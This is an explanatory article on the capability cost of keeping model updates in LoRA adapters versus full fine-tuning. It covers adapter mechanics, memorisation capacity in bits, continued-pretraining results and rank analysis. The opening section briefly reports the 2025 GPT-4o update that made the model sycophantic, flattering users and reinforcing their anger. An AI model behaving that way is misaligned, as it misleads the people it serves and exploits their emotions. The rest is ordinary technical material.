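# The capability cost of confining model updates to adapters instead of full fine-tuning

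## What is an adapter, and what could it cost to keep an update inside one?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Companies keep updating these models after release to correct faults or add knowledge and skills. They can train the whole network further, overwriting its weights, or they can leave the weights alone and train an adapter, a small extra set of numbers that works alongside the original model and can be detached later.

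Developers sometimes need to undo a change to a model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and reinforced their anger. Three days later the company began returning users to an earlier version, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Going back is simple when the faulty update is the latest one, but harder when the company wants to keep changes it has made since. Adapters make this easier because each change can be stored in its own file. However, that file may be too small to hold everything the model should learn.

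### Weights, gradient steps and full fine-tuning

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The network represents each token as a vector x, which is a list of numbers, and a layer multiplies x by a matrix W to produce a new vector Wx. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, the matrices belong to two main kinds of layer: attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately and hold most of the weights.

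Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the training text. The gradient of the loss measures how a slight change in each weight would change the loss. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with new examples, often many thousands of times. The learning rate sets the size of the steps.

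Full fine-tuning continues this procedure from an already trained model, the base model, and allows every weight to change. The difference between the old and new weights, called a dense update, is spread over all or most of the matrices and takes up as much space as the model itself. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) described this as a practical problem. One copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, took 350 gigabytes, so a hundred customised versions would have needed about 35 terabytes.

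### How an adapter works

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues described an early adapter design for language models in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019). They inserted small new layers into Google's BERT model, froze the original weights and trained a separate set of new layers for each task. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the adapters averaged 80.0 points against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, with new weights equal to 3.6% of the model per task. Training on a new task could not affect performance on an earlier one, since the two shared only frozen weights. But the inserted layers take extra time to run, and Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of up to 30% on the medium-sized version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, when it handled one short text at a time.

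Their alternative was low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, describe as the de facto standard among methods that train few weights. LoRA places the new weights beside an existing matrix instead of after it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is the frozen base matrix, with d rows and k columns. The trainable matrices are B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The engineer chooses r, called the rank, and usually keeps it small. The constant α sets how strongly the adapter acts, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune the training settings when the rank changes. The adapted model in effect uses the matrix W'. For an input x, the model computes Wx as before. It also uses A to compress x to r numbers and B to expand them to d numbers, then adds the result, scaled by α/r, to Wx.

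Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model is at first identical to the base. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradients for both matrices. If G is the gradient that full fine-tuning would use for W, the gradient for B is (α/r)GAᵀ and the gradient for A is (α/r)BᵀG, where the raised T marks a matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Because B starts at zero, A has no gradient at the first step and only B changes. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change. The paper describes the adapter as a gradient compressor, which receives the gradient that full fine-tuning would use only after A has reduced it to r directions.

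A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a size found in models of about 7 billion weights, has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the original number. But the adapter has two limits that full fine-tuning doesn't. Since A reduces 4,096 numbers to 16, the input can vary in at least 4,080 independent directions without changing what the adapter adds. The adapter can also only add mixtures of the 16 columns of B.

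A higher rank loosens the restriction, but the number of adapter weights grows in proportion. At rank 256, the adapter has 2,097,152 weights, or 12.5% as many as the matrix. Hu and colleagues note that applying LoRA to all the matrices roughly recovers the expressiveness of full fine-tuning once r reaches the full rank of the matrices, but at that rank A and B would together hold twice as many numbers as W.

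### Storing, merging and removing an adapter

A company that uses LoRA stores A and B for each matrix it has adapted, along with a few settings. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted two attention matrices per block at rank 4, and the resulting file was 35 megabytes. The base model and a hundred such adapters together take up about 354 gigabytes.

The company can then merge the adapter by computing W' once and saving it in place of W. The merged matrix has the same shape as W, so the model runs at its original speed. Anyone who still has A and B can subtract (α/r)BA to recover W. This is exact in algebra, but computers round weights to a limited precision, so adding and then subtracting can leave small errors. Someone who has only the merged matrix cannot tell which part of it came from the adapter.

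An unmerged adapter avoids the problem because the file that holds W never changes. To remove the adapter, the company runs the model without A and B, and every weight has exactly the value it had before.

Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, contrasts this with dense updates, which he calls structurally irreversible because no general procedure recovers the old model from the new weights alone. That is true, but a company that kept a checkpoint, or saved copy, of the old model can reload it. Exact removal is therefore a fairly weak argument for adapters by itself. Adapters have a clearer advantage when a model has received several updates and only one is bad. Reloading a checkpoint from before the bad update also undoes every later update, whereas an adapter stored in a separate file can be removed alone, provided that nobody trained the later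 adapters on top of it.

### Why an overseer might want separable updates

Keeping an update in an adapter also helps whoever has to check the model. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a released model's benchmark reports, red-team reviews (attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and any external sign-off all refer to one exact set of weights. Full fine-tuning changes those weights, and so does merging an adapter into them. An unmerged adapter leaves them unchanged, so an auditor can run the checked model with and without the update and compare the answers.

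Regulation also depends on what has changed in a model. The EU AI Act has provisions on "substantial modification" of high-risk systems, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices specify model changes in advance. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) sort 48 ways of modifying a trained model, with such rules in mind. They class retraining as a change to the whole model and LoRA as partial and modular. They leave open whether a given change needs new approval, because that depends on the technique, the use and the risk.

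Storing an update separately does not make it understood. The 131,072 numbers in the example are no easier to interpret than the 16.8 million they accompany, and a small file can have a large effect on the model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues state that the model with an update attached is a different function from the released one, and they do not claim that the release's validation carries over to it. The separate file gives an examiner a fixed baseline and a limited set of numbers to examine, but someone still has to examine them.

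### Three kinds of training and four kinds of cost

How much capability an adapter gives up probably depends on what the company wants to teach the model. Continued pretraining is further next-token training on a large body of raw text. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, uses example prompts with good answers, and can involve far less data. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) used up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematical text for continued pretraining, compared with instruction sets of 73 million and 103 million tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program or a person scores them, though the scorer may give a long answer only a single number. Training then makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

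"Cost" can also mean several things here. Suppose that full fine-tuning brings a model to 80% on some test. An adapter might level off at 75% however long the training goes on, which is a loss of final quality. It might instead reach 80% but need twice as many different examples, which matters most when experts must write them by hand. Or it might reach 80% on the same examples after more passes through them, and the company can decide whether having a separate file is worth the expense of the extra computing time. Most seriously, an adapter of a given rank might be unable to learn a task at all, however much data or computing time is used.

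If a researcher stops adapter training and full fine-tuning after the same number of steps and the adapter is behind, it may be learning more slowly or it may have hit a permanent ceiling. A comparison at one rank also cannot show that adapters in general are unable to learn the task, because a higher-rank adapter might succeed.

### Where the low-rank hypothesis came from

Earlier work on how many numbers a network needs to adjust led researchers to expect that a small adapter would be enough. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) froze a network's starting weights and trained only d new numbers, which a fixed random matrix expanded into changes to all the weights. They raised d until the network reached 90% of its normal performance and called that value of d the intrinsic dimension of the problem. It was about 750 for a network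 with 199,210 weights that recognised handwritten digits.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the same test to pretrained language models. RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, needed only about 200 trained numbers to reach 90% of the full fine-tuning result on a task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. Larger models tended to need fewer. However, 90% is a low threshold. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, then 76.5% counts as success, and blind guessing already gets about half the answers right on a yes-or-no task. A company that lost a tenth of its model's performance by using adapters would probably not consider the loss negligible.

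Inspired by this work, Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change in each weight matrix during fine-tuning has a low "intrinsic rank". Their hypothesis is an analogy to the earlier results and does not follow from them. Intrinsic dimension is the number of free parameters in the whole update, while a low rank restricts the form of the change within each matrix. For example, an update that trains only one number, used to scale a fixed random matrix, has dimension one, but the resulting change will almost always have full rank.

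The hypothesis therefore needed its own test, and results on the tasks of 2021 supported it. On WikiSQL, where the model turns questions into database queries, GPT-3 scored 73.4% with rank-1 adapters on two attention matrices per block, 73.5% with rank 64, and 73.8% with full fine-tuning. Scores varied randomly by about half a point. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to suffice for every task. They wrote in a footnote that if a task were in a different language from the one used in pretraining, retraining the whole model could certainly do better.

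Later measurements suggest that the rank of a dense update does not reliably predict the rank an adapter needs. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on code makes changes of much higher rank than typical adapters allow, though they add that a low-rank solution may exist even where training does not find it. *Behemoth* (2026), a study of model editing on synthetic data, found a case where an adapter needed more rank than the dense update suggested. When full fine-tuning changed a single fact, most of the change in the MLP layers fitted within a rank below 40. To make the same edit, LoRA generally had to adapt several blocks of the model at rank 32, or use rank 64 or more to adapt only one. Model size does not reliably predict the necessary rank either, so it has to be found by trying adapters on the task.

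Researchers who ran such trials on modern models have reached seemingly conflicting conclusions. Biderman and colleagues found that, at commonly used ranks, LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning in code and mathematics but also forgets less of what the base model knew. *LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025 by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA with the right settings matches full fine-tuning in most post-training, the stage that includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

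## How much information can an adapter hold?

The findings of Biderman and colleagues and of Thinking Machines could both be right if an adapter works as well as full fine-tuning until the training data exceed what it can hold. Thinking Machines gives roughly this explanation, saying that post-training datasets usually fit into an adapter while the very large datasets of continued pretraining do not. To check this, we need to measure the adapter's capacity and the size of the data in the same unit, bits.

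### Counting memorised bits

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. A compression program can use these predictions to record the token that actually follows in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one quarter takes two. The total for a text is its codelength. Better predictions give a shorter codelength, so when training shortens the codelength of a text, the weights must have gained information that helps to predict it.

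A model may compress a sentence of ordinary text well because it memorised the sentence or because it learned English grammar, and it is hard to tell which. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed this ambiguity by training models on random tokens. They drew each token independently from a list of 2,048 with equal probability, so each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and does not help predict the next. A sequence of 64 such tokens has an entropy of 704 bits, which is the shortest average codelength possible for a model that has never seen the sequence. If a trained model compresses the sequence to 300 bits, it must have memorised the other 404, because there was no pattern to learn.

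Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models from scratch on increasingly large sets of these sequences. The total number of memorised bits rose with the size of the set, then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of parameters (trainable weights). On average, the models stored 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit, so doubling the precision added little capacity. These are lower bounds, since gradient training may miss better ways to store the sequences. The figure also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter for transformers that memorised random labels.

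### The same test on a frozen base

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the method to adapters. Most of their tests used a very small base model, with 2.2 million weights, which they had pretrained on Wikipedia text. They froze it, attached a LoRA adapter and trained the adapter on a set of random sequences of 704 bits each. For every sequence x they then computed

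m(x) = max(0, 704 − codelength of x)

and added up the results. They repeated this with sets of different sizes, took the largest total as the adapter's capacity and divided it by the number of trainable parameters.

The base model assigns higher probability to text that resembles Wikipedia, so encoding a random sequence takes 1,165 bits on average, 461 more than with a model that treats all tokens as equally likely. Training has to remove this excess before the formula counts any memorised bits. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 random sequences that were not in the training set. The average was never more than 0.25 memorised bits per sequence, so the adapters had stored the particular sequences they were trained on.

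If an adapter is nearly full, a larger training set should not make it store much more. A rank-16 adapter with about 197,000 parameters stored 620,000 bits when trained on either 2,048 or 4,096 sequences and 653,000 bits when trained on 8,192, although the largest set contains four times as much information as the smallest.

Longer training made a bigger difference. Tan and colleagues took readings after 16,000 steps and at several later points up to 256,000. For each reading, they copied the run 80% of the way to that point and lowered the copy's learning rate to zero over the remaining steps, so every reading came from a finished training run. The readings at 16,000 steps were 14 to 34% below the final ones, and readings still rose by 2 to 7% between 128,000 and 256,000 steps. The table shows their readings on the small base.

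| What they trained | Rank | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter after 16,000 steps | Bits per parameter after 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights (full fine-tuning) | – | 2,215,488 | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on attention and MLP layers | 16 | 196,608 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers only | 5 | 38,400 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on attention and MLP layers | 3 | 36,864 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
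| LoRA on attention layers only | 8 | 36,864 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on attention and MLP layers | 1 | 12,288 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

The rank-16 adapter stored 86% as much information per parameter as full fine-tuning, and the rank-1 adapter stored about 61% as much. Going from rank 1 to rank 16 therefore multiplied the stored bits by about 23, while the number of parameters grew by a factor of 16. An adapter of reasonable rank holds less than the full model mainly because it has far fewer parameters, and only slightly because each parameter stores less.

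These figures come from training with extreme repetition. Each training step used 512 sequences, so over 256,000 steps the rank-16 adapter trained on each of its 4,096 sequences about 32,000 times. In the longest instruction-tuning runs of Biderman and colleagues, the model trained on each example 16 times. An adapter in a normal training run may store much less than the capacity Tan and colleagues measured.

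They also tested Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of pretrained models. A rank-1 adapter on the version with 0.5 billion weights stored 2.22 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 2.53 after 64,000. On the version with 1.5 billion weights, the figure was 2.00 after 16,000 steps. All three figures were still rising when training stopped.

When Tan and colleagues doubled the training set for the smaller Qwen model to 6,400 sequences, the adapter's measured memory fell to zero. The adapter had still learned the general character of the data, because the codelength of unseen random sequences fell from 1,068 bits to about 840. But it did not bring any training sequence below 704 bits, and the formula doesn't count reductions that stop short of that threshold.

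### Why placement matters

Tan and colleagues' attention-only and MLP-only adapters had almost the same number of parameters, but the MLP adapter stored 1.5 times as much information. On the smaller Qwen model it stored more than four times as much, 2.27 bits per parameter against 0.53. At a learning rate three times higher, the attention adapter stored nothing, while the MLP adapter did as well as before. Attention adapters may therefore be harder to train as well as have less capacity, and Tan and colleagues accept that other settings might narrow the gap.

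The likely reason is that an adapter on an MLP layer directly changes the vector the model uses to predict the next token, while an adapter on an attention layer can change only what the layer brings in from earlier positions and in what proportions. The attention adapter can therefore make a particular token follow a particular context only indirectly.

The same pattern appears in ordinary fine-tuning. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines compared a rank-256 adapter on the attention layers with a rank-128 adapter on the MLP layers. Both had about 250 million parameters, but the attention adapter learned clearly less well. The original LoRA experiments adapted only attention matrices, and many researchers copied that choice. Some of the older evidence against LoRA may therefore come from adapters on poorly chosen layers.

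The frozen base can also limit how much an adapter stores. Tan and colleagues attached a rank-16 adapter to an untrained network with random weights, and it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on the pretrained base after equally long training. It stored so little because the random network's output layer produced scores too small to give any token a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues also trained a single number that multiplied all the scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random network and 2.96 on the pretrained base. Pretraining therefore gives an adapter no extra room for arbitrary data, but it helps on real tasks because the base already contains much of what the task needs.

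### Storing facts

Companies want a model to learn facts more often than random tokens. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how many facts one adapter can store. Their PhoneBook dataset pairs invented names with invented phone numbers, and an answer counts only if every digit is right. Their other dataset, CounterFact, consists of false statements such as "Paris is in Italy", and its score measures how often the adapted model favours the false version over the true one. They trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens of facts. Every run had 1,500 steps of 8 examples each.

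Higher-rank adapters stored more facts. At any given rank, scores held up until the amount of data passed some threshold and then dropped sharply, and this threshold was higher for higher ranks. Back and colleagues also calculated each adapter's efficiency by dividing the largest number of tokens it could learn to a set standard by its number of parameters. Efficiency peaked at low ranks, around rank 4, which they took as a reason to try spreading facts over several small adapters.

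Tan and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with adapters storing more per parameter as the rank rose. The two findings would conflict if both experiments had filled their adapters, but the experiment with facts probably did not. Thinking Machines counts about 3 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, so the smallest adapter, at rank 2, has about 6 million and, at 2 bits each, room for 12 million bits. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so even random text carries at most 17 bits per token, or 340,000 bits in the largest dataset of 20,000 tokens. The smallest adapter should therefore have had room for about 35 times as much information as that dataset could contain.

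Low-rank adapters failed even though they had enough capacity, so something else must have limited them, most likely the short training. The efficiency measure is also limited by dataset size. No dataset exceeded 20,000 tokens, so an adapter that learned every token could not score any higher, and the efficiency of the largest adapters was bound to fall.

*How LoRA Remembers?* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that training was part of the problem. With ordinary training, a rank-32 adapter on a version of Llama-3.1-8B recalled 47.0% of the PhoneBook entries exactly. When training instead concentrated on tokens whose probability was still below one half, recall at the same rank rose to 96.1%. A model that always picks the likeliest token will already choose any token with a probability above one half, so further training on that token does not improve recall. On Qwen3-8B,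 ordinary training at rank 32 already reached 99.5%. These results also show that recall is a stricter test than storage, because an adapter can hold most of the bits of a telephone number and still get a digit wrong.

### How many bits are in a training set?

To tell whether a real dataset fits into an adapter, one also needs the dataset's size in bits. Thinking Machines proposes measuring it by adding up the loss over the first pass through the data. Suppose two people have identical copies of the base model and one wants to send the dataset to the other. The sender compresses the first batch using the model's predictions, both train their copies on that batch, and they repeat this with each later batch. The total length of the messages equals the total loss in bits, so someone who has the base model needs at most that many bits to reconstruct the dataset. The loss is usually around one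 bit per token for language-model data.

Thinking Machines assumes that an adapter holds 2 bits per parameter, a figure that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated from synthetic facts. That estimate is at the low end of the range that Tan and colleagues later measured for LoRA.

A rank-16 adapter on all the layers of a model with 7 billion weights has about 40 million parameters and can hold about 80 million bits. That is 10 megabytes of incompressible data, enough for many customer records. A rank-256 adapter has 16 times as many parameters and can hold about 1.3 billion bits. The 20 billion tokens that Biderman and colleagues used for continued pretraining contain about 20 billion bits, 15 times what the rank-256 adapter can hold. How much of its capacity an adapter uses to store training examples depends partly on the training method. Tan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning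 stored more of them than reinforcement learning did.

The whole model holds only 14 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, so the 20 billion tokens would not fit into it either, and the adapter's smaller capacity does not mean it must fail. At the 3.95 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured for full fine-tuning, the model would hold about 28 billion bits, but the same weights must also keep what it learned in pretraining.

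Pretraining exceeds the limit by far more. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store about a thousandth of that text, yet it became a capable model. Most of the information in a text, such as the exact wording of a sentence, does not help predict other texts. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on real web text, the models memorised examples until their capacity was full and only then began to improve on text they had not seen. One bit per token is therefore an upper limit on what an adapter might need to store, and Thinking Machines leaves open how much it really needs.

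Exceeding the capacity does not stop learning abruptly either. In Thinking Machines' experiments, a low-rank adapter kept pace with full fine-tuning for a number of steps that depended on its rank. After that its loss went on falling, but more slowly. Xu and colleagues found a similarly gradual relationship for memorised text. The reduction in loss, ΔL, followed the formula

ΔL = C · r^a · ℓ^(−b) + c

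where r is the rank, ℓ is the length of the text and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Since a and b are positive, a higher rank always helps and a longer text always makes the task harder, with no sudden break between success and failure. The formula covers only texts that the adapter had not yet learned well.

### Datasets that should have fitted

An adapter can fall short of full fine-tuning even when the one-bit-per-token estimate predicts that the dataset will fit easily. If one bit per token overstates the need, that can explain false alarms about large datasets, but not this shortfall. Biderman and colleagues instruction-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on 73 million tokens of code, or about 73 million bits by this estimate. A rank-16 adapter should barely have held that much, and a rank-64 adapter, with room for 320 million bits, should have held it more than four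 times over. Yet they needed rank 256 to match full fine-tuning.

A higher loss per token is unlikely to explain this, because the code would have to contain more than four bits per token to fill the rank-64 adapter. The amount of data does not explain it either, since rank 64 came close to full fine-tuning on Biderman and colleagues' mathematical instruction set, which was larger, at 103 million tokens. They suggest that English word problems are more like the model's pretraining text than code is, so the model needs to change less.

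The timing is also evidence against a capacity shortage. Adapters that were running out of capacity would keep up at first and fall behind later, as in Thinking Machines' experiments. In the code runs, the higher ranks were already ahead after the first pass through the data.

One possible explanation is that the code task needs changes in more directions than a low-rank adapter can make, however many bits it could store. Another is that low-rank adapters learn such changes more slowly. The scaling constant α can also distort comparisons between ranks. Biderman and colleagues found that a rank-256 adapter did much better with α at 512 than at 256 or 32, whatever the learning rate. But they kept α at twice the rank throughout the main comparison, so failing to raise α with rank cannot have caused the difference.

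Smaller datasets show a weaker version of the same effect. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared adapters of different ranks on two sets of business data, with about 1 million and 15 million tokens of answers. On a model with 4 billion weights, a rank-8 adapter has roughly 23 million parameters and should hold about 46 million bits, three times what the larger set contains. Its final loss was still 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher than a rank-64 adapter's (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Ranks above 64 brought almost no further gain. But the learning rate and α were not adjusted when the rank changed. Changing α alone at rank 64 moved the loss by up to 0.008 nats, so differences this small may have nothing to do with capacity.

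Figuerola Hurtado (2026), in *Data Quality over Capacity*, found a larger effect when he trained adapters to answer questions about a collection of documents without seeing the text. At rank 64, the share of known facts that the model recalled fell from 71% with 25 documents to 50% with 50 documents. Doubling the rank raised it to 64%. He attributes the fall to saturated capacity, but the rank-64 adapter had 103 million parameters. If each parameter holds 2 bits and each token takes one bit to store, the 50 documents would have had to average about 4 million tokens each to fill the adapter.

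Other changes had effects as large as doubling the rank. With 99 documents, a rank-256 adapter at first did worse than a rank-128 one, but halving the larger adapter's learning rate raised its recall from 47% to 62%. In an earlier test on 15 documents, shortening the model answers and dropping trivial questions raised overall accuracy from 58% to 86%. Figuerola Hurtado ran each experiment only once, on a compressed model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

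Capacity in bits sets a firm limit on how much an adapter can store exactly. Training is unlikely to fit a billion bits of random account numbers into a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-weight model, because even at 3.4 bits per parameter the adapter would hold only about 136 million bits. The limit is also a reason to expect trouble when an adapter has to learn from 20 billion tokens, but it can't predict how much capability the adapter will lose. For instruction sets of up to about 100 million tokens, the bit count is a poor guide to the rank a company needs, since higher ranks helped on the code data and the documents even though the smaller adapters should have had plenty of room.

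## What is lost when a model must learn from billions of words of new text?

Continued pretraining should be the hardest test for an adapter, because it supplies far more text than the adapter could memorise. The best-known evidence on what is lost comes from 2024 experiments by Biderman and colleagues. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) still uses them as a reference point, although the experiments used Llama-2-7B, a 2023 Meta model that is far weaker than current ones.

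### The design of the experiments

Biderman and colleagues trained the model on code and on mathematics, using both continued pretraining and instruction tuning. For continued pretraining they used 20 billion tokens of Python from GitHub and 20 billion tokens from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. OpenWebMath has only 14.7 billion tokens, so they repeated part of it. In every case they compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, with adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices.

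They tested the models at eight points between 0.25 and 20 billion tokens to see how the results changed with the amount of text. They trained each method in one long run. For each shorter duration, they went back to a saved copy from that run and retrained the last fifth of the duration while lowering the learning rate, so that every tested model had finished its training properly. For instruction tuning, they trained separate models for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 passes through the data.

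HumanEval, the code test, has 164 problems, each solved by writing a short Python program. The model wrote 50 programs for each problem, and the score is the share that passed all the checks. GSM8K, the math test, has 1,319 school-level word problems.

Biderman and colleagues report searching for the best learning rate for each method, but they show searches only for instruction tuning. In those, LoRA's best rate was about ten times higher than full fine-tuning's. Yet for continued pretraining, they used the same rate for both methods on code and a rate only four times higher for LoRA on mathematics. The adapters may therefore have learned more slowly than they could have, especially on code.

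### The scores

The table shows the percentage of problems solved after continued pretraining, on HumanEval for the models trained on code and on GSM8K for those trained on mathematics.

| Text | Method | 0.25 billion tokens | 1 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 16 billion | 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | LoRA, rank 16 | 14.3 | 14.1 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Code | LoRA, rank 64 | 14.2 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 17.6 | 19.4 | 19.6 |
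| Code | LoRA, rank 256 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 20.8 | 21.1 | 22.4 |
| Code | Full fine-tuning | 15.2 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 25.8 | 25.5 | 26.3 |
| Mathematics | LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Mathematics | LoRA, rank 64 | 16.3 | 15.0 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 17.9 | 16.3 |
| Mathematics | LoRA, rank 256 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 20.2 |
| Mathematics | Full fine-tuning | 15.5 | 16.5 | 22.4 | 23.8 | 28.3 | 29.3 |

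On code, the rank-256 adapter finished at 22.4%, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had already reached 21.8% after 4 billion tokens, so the adapter needed about five times as much text to reach about the same level. On mathematics, the adapter's best score was 20.3%. Full fine-tuning had passed that score after 4 billion tokens and finished at 29.3%.

The base model solved 14.5% of the GSM8K problems before this training. Full fine-tuning added 14.8 percentage points, and the best adapter added 5.8, about two fifths as much. After 20 billion tokens of mathematics, the rank-16 adapter scored only 1.3 points above the base model. Adapters of the same ranks did much better in instruction tuning, where rank 256 closed most of the gap with full fine-tuning.

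The mathematics result is more reliable than the code result. The final difference on code is about six problems out of 164, and it could easily change by a few points with another set of similar problems. The difference on mathematics is about 120 problems out of 1,319. However, each method had only one long run, so neither result accounts for variation between runs.

### Why more text widened the gap

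The gap between adapters and full fine-tuning was small at first, partly because full fine-tuning had not yet improved the model much either. On mathematics, the rank-256 adapter was 3.1 points behind after 4 billion tokens and 9.1 points behind after 20 billion. On code, the gap for rank 16 grew from 6.4 to 10.1 points over the same period, but the gap for rank 256 narrowed from 5.9 to 3.9 points as full fine-tuning levelled off and the adapter kept improving.

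A shortage of capacity may have slowed the adapter's learning and so widened the gap, but it cannot have set a firm ceiling on what the adapter learned about code. Counted in bits, a rank-256 adapter on this model should be full after about 1.3 billion tokens. Its code score rose from 14.3% after 1 billion tokens to 22.4% after 20 billion, so almost all of its improvement came after that point. The adapter was also already behind at 1 billion tokens, though only by about five problems.

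Another reason may be that an adapter can change the weights in only a fixed number of directions. Learning different kinds of text requires changes in different directions. A short run teaches mainly the most common patterns, which a few directions may cover. As rarer patterns accumulate, full fine-tuning can use new directions for them, while the adapter has to fit them into the directions it already has. This would explain why rank 16 stopped improving early on both subjects and why higher ranks improved further.

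A learning rate that was too low for the adapter could also have caused part of the gap. An adapter trained this way falls behind early and is still improving when training stops, as the rank-256 adapter did on code. This explanation is less convincing for mathematics, where the adapter had a higher learning rate and levelled off after 4 billion tokens while full fine-tuning kept improving.

### Does a high-rank update need a high-rank adapter?

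To find out how many directions full fine-tuning had used, Biderman and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the dense update of each matrix, ΔW. This method writes any matrix as a sum of simple matrices of rank one:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term reads one direction of the input (v), writes one direction of the output (u), and has a strength σ, called a singular value. The terms come in order of strength, and the first k of them give the best possible approximation of ΔW with rank k. Biderman and colleagues counted how many terms they needed to account for 90% of the total, measured in squared singular values. In other words, they looked for the smallest k for which

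(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ 0.9

where n is the full number of terms, 4,096 in this model.

They did this only for continued pretraining on code. After just 0.25 billion tokens, the changes had ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical adapters, and the ranks grew with further training. Ranks were higher in MLP layers than in attention layers, and higher in the middle of the network than at its two ends. For one attention matrix they examined in detail, k was above 1,500.

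If the model needed all of those directions, LoRA would lose its main practical advantage, because an adapter of rank 2,048 on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has as many weights as the matrix itself. The adapter would still be detachable. Zeng and Lee proved in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) that LoRA at this rank, half the model's width, can turn one transformer into any other of the same size. That guarantee covers the worst case, and a useful update should need a much lower rank.

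But the measurement does not distinguish useful directions from accidental ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random noise needs about 2,100 terms to reach 90%, so a dense update can get a very high rank from noise alone. Biderman and colleagues show that adding a little random noise to a matrix produces singular values much like those they found after full fine-tuning. Their optimiser, Lion, may also have raised the rank. It uses only the sign of each weight's proposed change and moves nearly all weights by the same amount, which usually turns a low-rank gradient into a high-rank step.

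A better test is to discard most of the directions and see whether the model still works. *PHLoRA* (2025) describes a way to do this after full fine-tuning. It keeps the r strongest directions of ΔW and writes them as the product of two thin matrices, which serves as an ordinary LoRA adapter without further training or data. If the adapter works as well as the full update, the discarded directions were unnecessary.

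*How Does SAM-3 Adapt?* (2026) reports such a test on SAM-3, a vision model. Most of the strength of the full fine-tuning update lay in relatively few directions. On a colon CT task, a copy of the update limited to its strongest directions performed better as the researchers raised its rank, but still worse than full fine-tuning. This is some evidence that the weaker directions matter, but the researchers copied only the changes to selected attention matrices, so the missing changes to other layers may explain part of the gap. Trained adapters also often changed different parts of the network than full fine-tuning did, so a low-rank solution can differ from a copy like this and could work even if the copy fails.

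Other results suggest that low rank is less restrictive than the measurement implies. LORO, a method from Li and colleagues, builds a model's weight matrices from thin factors throughout pretraining. It matched ordinary pretraining on a model with 1 billion weights, even though each whole matrix had low rank, not just the change to it. But LORO uses a special optimiser, so ordinary LoRA training might not find an equally good solution.

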